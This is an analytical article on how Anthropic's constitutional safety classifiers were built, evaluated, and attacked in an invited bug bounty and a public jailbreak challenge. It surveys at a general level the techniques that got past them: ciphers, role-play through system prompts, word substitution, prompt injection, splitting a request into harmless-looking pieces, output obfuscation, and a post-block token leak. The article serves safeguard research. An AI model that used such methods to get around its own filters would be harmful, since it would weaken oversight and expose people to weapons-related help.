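# Human red teams and bug bounties as tests of automatically hardened AI safety classifiers

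## What is a safety classifier, and how is it hardened by automated attacks?

A safety classifier is a model that screens requests to an AI system, or its answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. AI companies run these classifiers alongside language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers guard mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic trains them largely on software-generated text, including simulated attacks, and then asks people to try to break them. Some of these people work in human red teams, which look for weaknesses at the request of the system's owner or a researcher. Others join bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for each verified weakness they report.

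The classifier is a second line of defence. Developers first train the language model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but people regularly get around that training. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to give an answer its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks overwhelm the model with very long text, and others change the style of the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post introducing its own defence, Anthropic wrote that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind the post, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that in preliminary experiments they trained the model on attacks that had worked against it, but what it learned did not generalise reliably, for example from plain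 text to computer code.

Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that works on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues argue that a language model significantly helps a non-expert carry out a long technical process only if it answers nearly every question that comes up, gives specific detail, and is reliable, because a non-expert cannot check the answers. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten does not help with enough of the process. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions and in effect turns the guarded model into one without safeguards. This argument applies only to novices, however. A trained chemist who lacks a single fact could gain a lot from one answer, and a test built around universal jailbreaks would not count that answer as a failure.

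### Two classifiers around one model

The 2025 system puts an input classifier in front of the model and an output classifier behind it. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it. The output classifier may catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking prompt. But it reads only the answer, which may be unreadable if it is in a secret code, so Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, whatever the code was for. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that scores the answer together with its prompt.

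Anthropic treats these classifiers as one layer of protection among several. In its report on the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of safeguards for its more capable models, it lists real-time classifiers alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks.

### From written rules to training data

Training a constitutional classifier starts with a constitution, a document in which Anthropic lists, in plain language, the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed list includes high-school chemistry, common medicines and cooking. It also includes counterfeiting money and running phishing scams, which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons.

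Sharma and colleagues found that including text generated from the allowed list in the training data improved classifiers' robustness by over 40% compared with leaving it out. A classifier that recognizes harmless text well can be stricter about harmful text without blocking too much of the harmless text.

Next, an unguarded model, trained to be helpful and not to refuse, writes questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removes any refusals. Software then rewrites this material in many forms while keeping the meaning, a step called data augmentation. The software translates, paraphrases, varies the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, recasts text in the style of known jailbreaks, and chains these operations together.

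Another source is automated red teaming, in which software generates attacks on a system. Anthropic prompts an unguarded model to write new attacks, giving it a forbidden question and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. The model first outlines a whole conversation, then fills in each part, which lets it produce long attacks over many turns. Other unguarded models judge whether the attack drew a harmful answer from the target system. Successful attacks join a pool of examples that the model can imitate in later rounds.

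At first, classifiers trained on all of those successful attacks over-refused, meaning they blocked harmless requests. This happened because many of the attacks had drawn out something harmful without answering the question. The team therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with the answer an unguarded model gives when asked the original question directly. It balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

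The hardening described here is more limited than the phrase "hardened by automated attacks" suggests. When Sharma and colleagues used red-teaming data, the attacks and their harmless counterparts together generally made up under 2% of the training samples. The prototype that paid attackers tried to break was trained with such data, and the team found that it helped. The team left it out of the improved chemical-weapons classifiers, which produced the best-known numbers, because the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the boundary less clear. The automatic hardening in those classifiers came from augmentation, the mechanical disguising of synthetic questions and answers.

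Finally, Anthropic mixed in ordinary, harmless prompts and answers to limit over-refusal. It collected these from outside contractors instead of using its customers' conversations.

### Scoring an answer before it ends

Anthropic then fine-tunes a language model on this material, which means it continues training an existing model on the new task. The input classifier fills in a blank in a template about whether the dialogue was harmful, and the next word the model produces is the classification.

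The output classifier has a harder task because it must judge an answer before it is complete. A language model writes in tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of one, and users expect to see them as they appear, so the classifier produces a score at every token. The logistic function σ converts the raw score at token t, z_t, into a number between 0 and 1, p_t = σ(z_t), which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Once p_t passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

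During training, each answer has one label, harmful or harmless, and every token at which the classifier's score p_t differs from that label adds to the penalty. A smaller term trains the classifier on ordinary next-word prediction, which steadies the training. In use, a single high score stops the answer, so the running maximum, m_t = max(p_1, …, p_t), reflects how the classifier works better than p_t does. But training on the maximum sends the correction through only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Anthropic therefore trained on a blend, (1 − ω)·p_t + ω·m_t, and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

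A classifier that stops an answer midway may let harmful text out before the stop. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took the answers that only the output classifier had blocked and cut each one at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model then compared each fragment with an unguarded model's answer. Out of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, 117 produced fragments that were already harmful.

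### What the threshold trades away

Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks, but also more harmless requests. Anthropic set the prototype very strictly for its bug bounty, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chatbot, which is too much for a commercial product.

Some refusals are hard to judge even in hindsight. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) describes one case in which Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Anthropic granted that similar research could lead to vaccines but said it could also make the virus more dangerous. Whether the block was an over-refusal depends on the applicants' intentions, which changing the classifier's threshold would not reveal.

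Figures in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) show the same trade-off in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, and varied only the strictness of the safeguards. The standard settings blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The settings for verified defenders blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The settings for authorised attack testers blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attempts.

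A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a newer Anthropic method in which Claude rates each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compared how many attacks competing classifiers let through when each was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

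### The automated evaluation

For the improved 2025 classifiers, Sharma and colleagues built a large set of synthetic attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. They assembled each attack from parts. These came from published jailbreaks and Anthropic's own red teaming of prototypes, or were text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewording by a language model. They discarded attacks that failed to get a harmful answer even from an unguarded model, since any defence would look good against them.

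Anthropic puts the total at 10,000 prompts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, 86% of them succeeded. Adding the two classifiers reduced the success rate to 4.4%. The classifiers also outperformed versions of Claude that were instructed to act as a filter but not specially trained for it. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, which is some evidence that the set contained no universal jailbreak.

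With the classifiers, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues estimated from Anthropic's price list and a sample of real exchanges that compute rose by 23.7%. The classifiers blocked more in chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They wrongly flagged 26.05% of graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, a test set written by experts, compared with 1.50% of the easier chemistry questions from another test set, MMLU. These errors have little effect on the average over all traffic because few people ask Claude about advanced chemistry.

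Both the share of queries flagged and the compute used have since fallen. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much compute as their version of the previous generation.

### How the grader decides that an attack worked

A long and fluent answer can be useless to an attacker, so the evaluation needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic uses a rubric grader, a language model that scores each answer against a list of points. To build the rubric for a forbidden question, the team samples five answers from an unguarded model, has a language model list the key phrases in each one by topic, and merges the points that recur into one rubric. The team also computes α, the average number of rubric topics that an unguarded answer covers. For most questions, α is about two-thirds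 of the topics in the rubric.

To grade an attack, a language model first decodes or translates the answer into plain English if needed. The grader then gives one point for each topic the answer touches on. Another model uses the question, the answer and the score to judge whether the answer addresses the question. A separate check discards refusals.

The pass mark is max(2, ⌈α/4⌉) topics, where α is the average number of topics that unguarded answers cover. If they cover 10 on average, the pass mark is three. In the bug bounty it was ⌈α/2⌉, which would be five, and Anthropic skipped the further model's check. The automated evaluation is therefore harsher on the classifiers because of its lower pass mark but more lenient because of the further check, and its success rates are not directly comparable with those of the bounty.

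Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric counts topics and sometimes fails to separate general knowledge from instructions someone could act on. Anthropic also built the attacks, the defence and the grader, so the 4.4% is a developer's measurement of its own product.

### What "held out" means here

A held-out test uses cases that played no part in building or tuning the system. The attacks shared some disguises with the training data, so Sharma and colleagues set apart 5,681 attempts that used only techniques and transformations absent from the data augmentation. Some of the jailbreaks were entirely new, and some were designed specifically to attack classifier-guarded systems. This helps show whether a classifier has learned to recognise dangerous chemistry or has only memorised disguises. Larger input classifiers lost less performance on unfamiliar disguises, and training on more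 kinds of transformation generally helped too.

The term "held-out" overstates how new these jailbreak attempts were to the system. The team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in the jailbreak set itself, within fixed limits on false alarms, so the test cases influenced the tuning. The attempts were also new only to the input classifier, because the transformations change the prompt but not necessarily the model's answer. Output classifiers did better on the held-out attempts, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that the stranger jailbreaks spoil the model's answers in ways that make them easier to spot. Their paper reports that the guarded system refused over 95% of held-out attempts, against 14% without classifiers, while Anthropic gives the same rates for all 10,000 prompts.

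The larger limit of this test is that it is static, meaning the attacks come from a fixed list and do not change in response to what the classifier blocks or misses. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the particular defence behaves. A person can reword a blocked message, or try to get the rest of a partial answer. About 440 of the 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded, and the evaluation only counted them, whereas a human attacker would have used them as starting points for further attacks.

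Better data does not remove this limit. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges by human red teamers whose work had never entered the training data, which is stricter than holding out only techniques. One of their low-compute classifiers let only about 1.4% through. They still call this "static jailbreak data" and rest their main claims about robustness on live human red teaming. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That rate covers one known technique and implies little about new ones.

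Automated red teaming is somewhat adaptive, since each round can imitate earlier successes, but Anthropic used it to make training data, not to run this evaluation. It also starts from techniques that people invented, because the attacking model works from descriptions of published jailbreaks and of newer ones that Anthropic's staff found in the prototypes. Software recombined these techniques on a scale that no team could match by hand, but it is much less clear whether it can produce new kinds of techniques.

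Anthropic therefore also had people try to break its classifiers. They found no universal jailbreak in the first bounty, but one was found in a public challenge soon after. What do people find that tests assembled from known techniques miss? And are thousands of hours of mostly failed attempts a sound test of how a classifier will hold up against attacks it was not trained on?

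## How did constitutional classifiers fare against paid human attackers?

Anthropic ran two contests with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. The first was an invitation-only bounty on a prototype, which lasted two months and followed a call for applicants in August 2024. The second was a week-long public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic chose the questions, set the grading rules and published the results of both contests, so neither result comes from an independent evaluator.

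### Who took part in the invited bounty

Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty with HackerOne for safety problems in its public models, and the new programme covered a safeguard it had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic's call for applicants, offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and set a deadline of 16 August. Under its rules, a jailbreak was universal if it could get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. This rule is easy to apply, but the results depend heavily on which questions the organisers pick, because a few questions represent a whole field of dangerous knowledge.

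About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored their answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, all but six of them through this process. Most said they had attacked language models before. Some were full-time bounty hunters, and others were academics or newcomers. Only 183 became active, which Sharma and colleagues define as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

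These attackers targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version), guarded by input and output classifiers that Anthropic had fine-tuned from the same model. Anthropic described the architecture to them and let them use any technique. The call for applicants had mentioned cybersecurity as well as CBRN weapons, but all ten questions were about CBRN. Anthropic chose questions whose answers it did not consider hazardous to share.

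### Grading and payment

Participants filed each jailbreak as a report containing the model's answers, decoded into plain text if necessary, and the message IDs. HackerOne's staff used Claude to grade the answers against Anthropic's rubrics. An answer passed if it scored at least half of an unguarded model's average ("half detail"). If at least two answers in a report passed, the original messages were looked up by ID and graded again, which made it hard to get paid for an edited answer.

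The payout rose with the number of questions answered, so a participant could earn money without a universal jailbreak. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed, but not the scores, and could resubmit the report once. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all, including almost $3,000 to participants who answered a survey about their hours.

### What the reports achieved

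HackerOne received 113 reports. The analysis leaves out 28 of them: 17 that did not apply, nine that attacked the wrong subject and two replaced by resubmissions. None of the reports answered all ten questions at half detail, though nine answered more than six.

Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. By that standard, no single report contained answers to more than five of the ten questions. Because an attacker can use different jailbreaks for different questions, the team also pooled each person's reports. The most successful person then had answers to six questions.

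How reassuring the bounty results are depends on what counts as a successful attack. In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight questions, or three-quarters, at half detail. Any of the nine best bounty reports that answered eight or nine questions would meet that threshold, yet none of them counted as a universal jailbreak. On his weblog, Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. Anthropic's argument that novices need nearly every answer is a reply to this criticism.

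The questions also differed a lot in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest one at half detail, and only four answered the hardest. Nobody answered all ten partly because the one or two hardest questions were so difficult. If Anthropic had chosen easier questions, the same attackers might have produced a universal jailbreak by its definition. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

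The raw scores may overstate the attackers' success. When the team read the highest-scoring reports, it found that many had earned points through very long answers, or through questions reworded so heavily that the answers no longer served the original purpose. It concluded that many of these outputs were much less useful than their scores implied, and that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. This is plausible, and the paper prints two examples, but the team was judging its own defence and acknowledges that the rubric could produce errors in both directions.

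Participants were paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to keep going until it matched. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive. The result at full detail, at most five questions answered per report, is therefore weaker evidence of the classifiers' robustness than it looks.

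One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but the team found an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Anthropic attributed this to the software around the classifier and did not count it. That is the right call for measuring what the classifier can recognise, because it had recognised the harmful text. But somebody still got harmful information out of the system, and a company that deploys a classifier has to worry about the surrounding software as well as the classifier itself.

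### How Anthropic estimated the hours

The best-known number from the invited bounty, "over 3,000 hours", is an estimate. Anthropic logged when each participant sent queries, but not the time they spent thinking or drafting in between.

The team therefore divided time into blocks of equal length d and counted a participant as working during any block in which they sent at least one query. They estimated total effort as T = d × B, where B is the number of active blocks summed over all participants. For example, if d were 30 minutes, a participant who sent queries at 14:05, 14:20 and 16:10 would have two active blocks, which count as one hour of work.

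The estimate depends heavily on d. If d is too small, the method leaves out pauses in which people were still working, and if it is too large, the method counts breaks as work. To choose d, the team surveyed participants partway through the programme, and 69 of them reported how many hours they had spent. Anthropic paid $50 for each response and told participants that the payment did not depend on the number of hours. The team then chose the d that brought the method's total for these participants closest to their reported total. Using this d for the whole programme gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours.

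The team estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means re-estimating a quantity on many random resamples of the same data to see how much it varies. They resampled the survey respondents 100,000 times. To check the resulting interval, they randomly split the 69 respondents 1,000 times into 45 for fitting d and 24 for testing. An ordinary 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled estimates, but the team had to widen it to about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile before it contained the test respondents' reported hours 90% of the time. Plain bootstrapping had therefore badly understated the uncertainty. The widened interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and "over 3,000" is its lower end, rounded down.

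Quoting the lower end was cautious, but all of the figures rest on self-reported hours, which Sharma and colleagues note may be too high. If everyone had overstated their hours by a third, the mean would fall to roughly 3,500 hours and the lower end to roughly 2,400. Automated querying could also have distorted the total, since a script can keep a block active while its owner sleeps. When the team reran the estimate without queries that arrived more than one and a half times as fast as the fastest manual user's, the mean moved by less than 150 hours.

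### What the prototype's refusals mean for the result

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so an attacker roughly had to make a request look more innocent than almost half of what normal users type. The 3,000 hours of red teaming tested how well that system resisted attack.

To see whether the result held for more practical systems, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty queries against several set-ups and counted the answers that reached half detail. With no safeguards, about 16% succeeded. This rate is surprisingly low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers, so even an unguarded model often failed to give the answer the rubric required. Claude's ordinary refusal training reduced the rate to about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

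Classifiers built with the improved method did better still on these recorded queries, and they refused only about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. But the participants had aimed their attacks at the prototype. The team cautions that the comparison may not be fully representative, because people facing the improved classifiers would have seen different blocks and tried different things. Replaying old attacks has the same weakness as the synthetic evaluation, since the attacker cannot respond. When Anthropic published the paper, it had not reported any results from people adapting their attacks to the improved classifiers.

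### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic ran a public demo from 3 February 2025, the day it announced the research, to 10 February. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. On launch day, VentureBeat described the aim as beating all eight levels with one jailbreak. Claude graded each submission by whether the answer shared enough detail with one from an internal model without safeguards. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could work against a fixed target.

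Anthropic offered no prize at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported criticism that the company was crowdsourcing its security from volunteers, and quoted a Twitter user's complaint that the community would be doing Anthropic's work "with no reward". On 5 February, the third day, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

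Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count probably leaves some people out. Anthropic's chart of the levels also shows 339 users passing the first question, which suggests that it counted only those who got past level one. Anthropic published a range for its estimate of the hours spent on the invited bounty, but not for this total.

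Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Valen Tagliabue was the first. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team, were the first to pass with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered Hunter Senft-Grupp's attack borderline because he had to feed the model parts of the answer to pass the last question and make substantial changes for some of the others. The other two entrants, Tagliabue and Andres Aldana, used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

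Anthropic awarded both announced prizes and decided to pay the other two entrants as well, for a total of $55,000. The successful attacks mostly disguised the request or the answer, or presented the exchange as fiction.

Anthropic decided which jailbreaks counted as universal and which as borderline, and that decision affects the headline count of one universal jailbreak. A malicious user would care more that four entrants ended the week with detailed answers to every question. The closest comparable result from the invited bounty is that the best participant's reports, taken together, gave fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions.

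### Errors in the automated grader

After the challenge, Anthropic reviewed the grader's records and published the faults it found. The grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for question four. To address this, Anthropic reran the grading with extra decoding steps and an unguarded model, which suggests that the original grader had refused because the content was dangerous. About 1% of the refused question-four submissions would have passed on a rerun, or roughly one in a thousand of all submissions for that question. Across all questions, a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

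Most participants who had this problem reran the grader. The errors could also have affected who finished, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two users who had passed question seven but not question eight. The number of entrants who passed every level stayed at four.

These errors were small and may have slowed a few people down, which would make the defence look slightly stronger than it was. They do not establish how good the grader was, because Anthropic measured how often a rerun would have changed a verdict, not how often a passing answer would have helped someone make a weapon. In the invited bounty, the team had found many high-scoring answers that it considered of little use, but it published no comparable review of the answers that passed in the public challenge.

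### Which classifiers did the public attack?

In its account of the challenge, Anthropic says it invited people to attack "a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet" guarded by its new technique. HackerOne calls the target a demo version of the same model. Neither account specifies the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers, the threshold or the refusal rate.

The evidence suggests that the demo used the improved chemical-weapons classifiers, or something close to them. The demo covered only chemical weapons, as the improved classifiers do, while the prototype guarded against CBRN in general. Anthropic also said it wanted to stress-test the system before putting the method into its products, a test that would make little sense for a version that refused 44% of traffic.

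Anthropic's January 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* comes closest to a confirmation. It attributes the improved classifiers' published results to a first generation of classifiers, then mentions a bug bounty on "the system" in which participants found one universal jailbreak, a count that matches only the public challenge.

The improved classifiers' refusal figures cannot be assumed to apply to the demo, which may have used different classifiers or a different threshold. The post treats the first generation as a single system, although the prototype and the improved classifiers differed in size, training data and written rules. Anthropic also had other versions in circulation, and it thanks Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute for red teaming prototypes other than the one in the bounty. An operator can also change a classifier's threshold without retraining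 it, so even the same classifiers could have been stricter or looser in the demo than in the published evaluation.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two months, after applications closed in August 2024 | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339, from the general public |
| System tested | Prototype classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarding the June 2024 version of that model | A demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet; classifier version not stated |
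| Domain | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8, one per level |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, then one resubmission per report | An automated verdict on each submission |
| Prize | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of questions answered; $95,000 paid | None until 5 February, then $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to finish; $55,000 paid |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | Not stated |
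| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Best result | No report answered all ten questions at half detail | Four entrants passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

### Why "held for 3,000 hours" and "fell on day six" are both true

The 3,000 hours are the combined work of everyone in the invited bounty over two months. The six days are calendar time, during which hundreds of people worked on the demo at once.

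Most of the apparent gap between the two contests disappears if we compare them by hours of work. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of the paper, posted on 9 February that somebody had passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours (reproduced in The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic gave the same totals after the challenge closed, so either little happened on the last day or nobody updated the count. Either way, participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the demo before anyone passed every level, while the whole invited bounty amounted to between 3,242 and 7,417 hours. On effort alone it is hard to tell which system was stronger, and luck could explain why one contest produced a single universal jailbreak and the other none.

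The systems probably differed too, and I expect this mattered more than any other difference in the comparison if the demo's refusal rate was close to that of a commercial product. Attackers would then have had far more room than they had against the prototype. Cunningham and colleagues later had red teamers attack a system with the same two-classifier design, set to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. The red teamers found four jailbreaks that answered every target question at half detail. This supports the explanation but doesn't replicate the demo, since the attacks took 695,000 queries and the system guarded a newer model.

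The rules favoured the public challenge's participants in some ways. They had eight questions instead of ten, all about one kind of weapon, so a trick that worked on one question was more likely to work on the next. They could also get a verdict from software on each attempt, whereas participants in the invited bounty had to file a report and could resubmit it once. The pass marks may also have differed. The invited bounty required half of an unguarded model's score, but Anthropic gave no figure for the overlap that the demo's grader required. However, participants in the invited bounty had two months and could earn money for partial success from the start, while the public had a week and no prize for the first two days.

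The results would not contradict each other even if the system had been identical. "No universal jailbreak was discovered" means that 183 people did not find one in two months. One may still have existed, and somebody could have found it in the next hour.

### Which headlines overstated the results

Several outlets reported the prototype's result as if it applied to Claude. MSPoweruser published *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* while Anthropic was still inviting people to attack the demo. The classifiers were not yet in Anthropic's products, so the public versions of Claude were no harder to jailbreak than before. TechRadar reported in its headline that, according to Anthropic, the new system "can stop almost all AI jailbreaks". The closest support for this is the 95% figure from the synthetic evaluation, which covered only a fixed list of attacks on questions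 about chemical weapons.

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the invited bounty, nearly all of it for jailbreaks that worked on some of the questions, but ETCentric's *Anthropic Will Award Cash for Jailbreaking AI Defense System* (2025) reported that none of the participants had claimed an award. BGR confused the two contests, telling readers they could win $15,000 by getting answers to ten questions. Those were the terms of the invited bounty, which had already finished. Willison called the demo a "public continuation" of the earlier red teaming, which fairly describes its purpose but could lead readers to assume that the public was attacking the same system.

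The Decoder erred in the other direction. Its update opened by saying someone had bypassed all the security mechanisms protecting Anthropic's model within six days, when the entrant had passed eight questions about chemical weapons on a demo. The article also reported Leike's caveat that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which was true when he wrote it but not by the time the challenge closed.

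The title of Anthropic's paper describes a defence against universal jailbreaks "across thousands of hours of red teaming", and the abstract reports only a small rise in refusals, so a reader who skims could also wrongly conclude that one system achieved both. Those hours of red teaming tested the prototype, while the low refusal rate was measured on the improved classifiers. The abstract does distinguish an "early" system from "enhanced" ones. Anthropic's January 2026 post makes the history harder to follow because it mentions the universal jailbreak from the public challenge but omits the invited bounty, in which nobody found one.

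## What did human attackers find that the automated tests had missed?

Human attackers found weaknesses in the grader that scored their answers, in the software that delivered the answers, and in the classifiers themselves. Few of their techniques were new. Anthropic's training and test material already covered ciphers, role-play and rewording, but people still got through with these techniques by adapting them to the defence they faced. Later testing exposed a more basic flaw in the 2025 design, which was that neither classifier read the question and the answer together.

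### Long, vague answers that satisfied the grader

Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the invited bounty mostly beat the grader rather than the classifiers, through heavy rewording and very long answers. The rewording made dangerous questions read like ordinary science, which also got them past the input classifier.

The paper includes two such submissions for a question about extracting a plant toxin. The rubric had 12 topics, five points were needed to pass, and an unguarded model's answer scored ten. One submission scored eight with a single prompt. The other scored five by combining the answers to four prompts, two of which earned no points. Neither submission mentioned the toxin, and the team judged both less useful for the original task than the unguarded answer.

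The synthetic evaluation could not have exposed this weakness, because the team threw out any reworded prompt whose answer no longer overlapped enough with the answer to the original question. The evaluation also included the check by another model that the team had skipped in the bounty. Reviewing results by hand, the team found that this check reduced the number of harmless answers that the grader marked as harmful.

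Many early attacks from Anthropic's automated red teaming also failed to get the question answered. People and software that work towards a score both tend to find the easiest way to raise it, so this failure is weak evidence that people are more inventive than software.

### Text that slipped out after the block

The bounty's only apparent universal jailbreak relied on a fault outside the output classifier. The fault could let through text on any subject after the classifier had flagged it, which is probably why the jailbreak looked universal.

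An offline test of the classifier cannot find a fault like this. In their check on truncated answers, for example, Sharma and colleagues assumed that the software stops the text at the token where the score crosses the threshold, but in the bounty it didn't. An automated test could have caught the fault by sending prompts through the running service and comparing the returned text with the classifier's scores. People caught it because they were attacking the whole system as a user would encounter it.

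Cunningham and colleagues report that they again found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks during later development and human red teaming. They now treat the reliability of the surrounding software as a security requirement and recommend testing the system end to end.

### Familiar techniques that still worked

Anthropic reported that the most successful types of attack in its public challenge included using ciphers and encodings to get answers past the output classifier, replacing telling words with innocuous ones, role-play, and prompt injection. Participants often set up the role-play through the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. Prompt injection is text written to look like an instruction and override the real ones.

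Most of this was already in Anthropic's material, which included disguises in the training data and ciphers in the synthetic test. The template around each dialogue also included instructions for the input classifier to look for fictional framing, obvious substitutions and requests buried in harmless text.

A type of attack can therefore appear in the training data and still work. A request can be reworded in countless ways, and a classifier learns from only a sample of them. The template also included a rule against flagging an innocent-looking conversation merely because it could have a hidden meaning, which helps well-disguised attacks. Any usable classifier needs a rule like this, since almost any recipe or set of instructions could be code for something else. An attacker then has to make the exchange look ordinary enough for the rule to apply, which people can do by trial and error.

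### Which well-known jailbreaks failed

Some of the best-known universal jailbreaks did not appear in the successful reports from the invited bounty. Sharma and colleagues name many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with sample dialogues in which an AI complies with harmful requests, and a published template called "God-Mode". Both work on models without classifiers, but they leave the harmful request undisguised, so the input classifier can recognise it. The output classifier can also catch the answer however the attacker obtained it.

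The absence of these attacks from the successful reports does not prove that many people tried them and failed. Participants in Anthropic's survey mentioned related techniques, including prompts with a few worked examples and the "Do Anything Now" template, which tells the model to play a character without rules, but the paper gives no success rate for each technique. Some participants also used other language models to develop their attacks, so the human red teaming was partly automated.

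The prototype's strictness probably affected these results too, because openly harmful requests had little chance of succeeding, which gave participants good reason to hide what they wanted.

### Attacks on the gap between two filters

Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack that got past the 2025 design. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces inside a longer text for the model to reassemble. The input classifier may not detect the request even though it processes the whole prompt. An output obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance with metaphors or substituted names, so that it looks harmless to the output classifier. Attackers could combine the two to hide both the request and the answer.

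An output classifier can learn to recognise some disguised answers, such as those in a standard encoding, because they can be decoded without the question. Answers whose meaning depends on the question are harder to detect, because the output classifier never receives the question.

Anthropic had foreseen this problem, so it trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. The later attacks succeeded when the prompt did not look like such an attempt.

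### New types of attack or new combinations?

The published evidence points mostly to new combinations. The table compares each weakness with the automated material that Anthropic described in 2025.

| What people used | Where it worked | Was it in the automated material? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rewording and very long answers | Invited bounty, mainly against the grader | Paraphrases were in the training data; the test discarded prompts that had drifted from the question |
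| Text sent after the block | Invited bounty | No; the fault was in the surrounding software |
| Ciphers and encodings | Public challenge | Yes, in the test; Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block codes |
| Role-play | Public challenge | Yes; the classifier's template warned of it |
| Innocuous words in place of telling ones | Public challenge | Yes, as paraphrase and as obvious substitutions |
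| Prompt injection | Public challenge | Not named in the description of the training data |
| Requests split into harmless-looking pieces | Later testing of the 2025 design | Partly; the template warned of buried requests but did not mention splitting |
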